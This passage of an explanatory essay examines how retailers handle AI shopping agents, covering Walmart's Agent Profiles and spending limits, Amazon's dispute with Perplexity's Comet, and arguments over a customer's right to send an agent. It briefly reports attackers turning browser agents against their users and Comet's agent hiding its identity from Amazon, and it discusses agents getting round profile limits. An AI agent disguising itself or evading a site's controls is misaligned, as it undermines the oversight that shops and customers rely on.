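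Home Depot was still discussing with Meta how Muse should identify itself when PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) appeared in late October. A company that does nothing in effect allows agents to sign in as the customer, with all the customer's rights.

### Walmart's Agent Profiles

Walmart announced its alternative, Agent Profiles, on October 21 in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Until then, an agent shopping at Walmart used the customer's login, so the order history didn't distinguish the agent's purchases from the customer's. Agent Profiles list them separately. A household that uses both Muse and ChatGPT would have a profile for each, with separate permissions.

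*Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) describes how customers control agents that shop through the Walmart Agent Gateway, a direct connection to the company's systems. The first time an agent shops there, Walmart creates a profile for it, and the customer then signs in to Walmart to link the profile to their account. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy up to a limit (Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200). The customer can also turn the agent off at any time.

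The agent can't access payment card data. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* adds that the profiles are open to every account holder and don't require a paid membership. Walmart says that agents see the same prices as people, and its normal returns policy applies when an agent gets an order wrong, according to iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*. Returning an order is simpler for the customer than arguing with a bank over who authorised the purchase.

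Walmart compares setting up a profile to adding a cardholder to a credit card. The comparison fits the limit and the separate record, but it is less exact about what the limit covers, because Walmart's announcement didn't say whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month. If a hijacked agent placed one $100 order a day for 30 days, a monthly limit of $100 would hold the loss to $100, while a $100 limit on each order would allow a loss of $3,000.

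By late November, Walmart had started introducing the profiles, and its connection to Muse was due on November 24, in time for Black Friday, according to Digiday. Walmart's technical manual indicates that Muse should be able to use the connection to search for products, fill a cart, question Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, and, with the customer's permission, complete an order. The manual does not establish how reliably the system does this.

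Under this arrangement, customers can limit an agent that Walmart accepts, but they can't make Walmart accept one. The gateway was an invitation-only test in October, and Walmart can block agents that don't follow its terms.

### The case for refusing

Security is the most serious reason for a website to refuse an agent. Brave's attack on Comet and the leaks that Wang, Chen and colleagues measured show that attackers can turn a browser agent against its user. Amazon's evidence about its own store was thinner. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert couldn't fully replicate the risks, and only one of the risks cited in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon. The security argument is stronger for a bank, where a single transfer can cost the customer far more than an unwanted parcel.

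Agents can also cost the company money when nobody attacks them. Descope, which sells sign-in software for agents, argues that a company that can't tell an agent from its customer will probably pay for mistakes through disputed orders, returns and support calls. Amazon says its staff have also spent time tracing Comet and rebuilding the blocks against it. These are reasonable objections to unidentified agents, but they apply much less to an agent with its own profile, whose orders the company can recognise.

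Amazon also claims in its letter that Comet makes shopping worse. For example, it says the agent may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Smith found this harm rather abstract and questioned how much it would damage Amazon's reputation, since customers had chosen to use the agent. A customer who cares about combined deliveries can also stop using Comet.

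The letter doesn't mention advertising, although Amazon has a lot of advertising revenue to lose. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at $68.6 billion. Brands pay for prominent places on the page because people notice them. Perplexity said that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. As a rough illustration, if 1% of the shopping shifted to agents and advertising revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $686 million a year.

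Agents would also deprive the store of data on how people browse, as The Daily Upside's *Amazon-Perplexity Lawsuit Heralds Start of Shop-Bot Wars* points out. And in a survey reported by PYMNTS, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales that agents bring. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep blocking agents even after their makers fix the security problems, though its security concerns may still be sincere. Walmart sells advertising too, so its gateway doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

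### The case for a right to send an agent

The simplest argument for such a right is that the customer may already do everything the agent would do. Someone allowed to reorder cat food on Amazon doesn't obviously lose that right by using software to click the buttons. Smith gave this some weight, writing that an order against Perplexity would impair consumer choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says that it and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. But an argument against using criminal law is narrower than an argument that every website must serve every agent.

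Competition is a stronger reason for a right that goes beyond hacking law. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Amazon blocks outside agents while promoting its own, including Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. If every large shop did the same, customers would need a different agent for each one, and no shop would have much reason to let its agent recommend a rival's lower price. An independent agent could compare prices across all the shops. Amazon responds that an app selling another company's goods should respect that company's decision about whether to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants.

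A right to send an agent could also help disabled customers. Someone who can't see a page or use a mouse may need software to operate a website, and an agent that understands spoken requests could complete a checkout that a simpler tool can't. A block on all automated clicking could shut out these customers. Smith's opinion doesn't discuss them, and it isn't clear how a website could make an exception for them without asking customers to disclose a disability.

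The companies defending customer choice also have money at stake. Perplexity told the court that it could lose users, market share and its "first-mover advantage" if it were banned, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Meta plans to collect fees on the sales that Muse helps complete. An agent whose maker earns a commission may not recommend the cheapest shop either, so a customer who switched from Amazon's agent to Meta's might get recommendations shaped by Meta's interests instead of Amazon's.

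A right to send an agent could have conditions. A rule modelled on Europe's licensing of payment companies could let a website demand identification and enforce limits, but forbid it to turn an agent away merely because a competitor made it. Regulators would have to decide which refusals were really about security, and that would be difficult because a company that wanted both to protect security and to block a competitor would cite only security.

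### What blocking does to honest agents

A website can block only the agents it recognises. If it blocks all of those, an agent has a reason to pass as its user. In the Perplexity case, Comet's agent did not send an honest user-agent string, the line of text with which a browser identifies itself. An honest string would have let Amazon block the agent.

Blocking agents is bad for the customer as well as the website, because it can push agents towards the full, untraceable logins that make them dangerous.

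Companies that make agents don't always respond that way, though. Muse didn't identify itself when Amazon blocked it in September, but it has signed some of its requests since around October 12, according to the security company DataDome. The block may not have caused the change, since Meta was already working on its own protocol for agents. Still, a large company with business partners to keep has more to lose from disguising its agent than a small one. Almost nothing can stop an individual from running a disguised agent at home.

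Walmart's policy gives agents a better reason to identify themselves, because those that do get a faster connection than the ordinary website offers. But an agent that also has the account password could avoid the profile's limits by signing in on the website, and Walmart's terms deter this only if Walmart can detect it.

So far, the question seems to affect few purchases. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said in autumn 2026 that outside agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total". The company handled 993 million orders in that quarter alone. If "several hundred" means 500, agents accounted for at most about one order in two million. But DoorDash could count only the agents it recognised, so its figure may omit orders that agents placed through a customer's own login.
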